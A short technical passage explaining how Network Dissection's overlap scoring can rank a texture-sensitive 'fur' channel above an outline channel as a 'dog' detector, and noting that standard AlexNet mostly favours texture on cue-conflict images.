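The way Network Dissection scores overlap may help to explain this. Suppose a dog covers 100 positions in a picture. A channel that responds to fur fires on 60 of them and on 20 positions of a nearby rug. The dog and the channel's response together cover 120 positions, so the overlap is 60 / 120, or 50%. A channel that responds to the dog's outline fires on 20 positions along the edge, half of them just outside the dog, so its overlap is 10 / 110, or 9%. The fur channel scores higher as a "dog" channel because fur fills more of the marked region, even though the channel would also fire on the rug without the dog.

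This is one possible mechanism, and none of these studies tested it directly. Late activation maps are also coarse enough to blur much of the difference between an outline and a filled region. But the counts rule out the simple reading that more object-labelled channels mean more reliance on shape. The standard AlexNet has 30 more "dog" channels than the adversarially trained one, yet when it gives either the shape or the texture answer on a cue-conflict image, it gives the texture answer about three quarters of the time.
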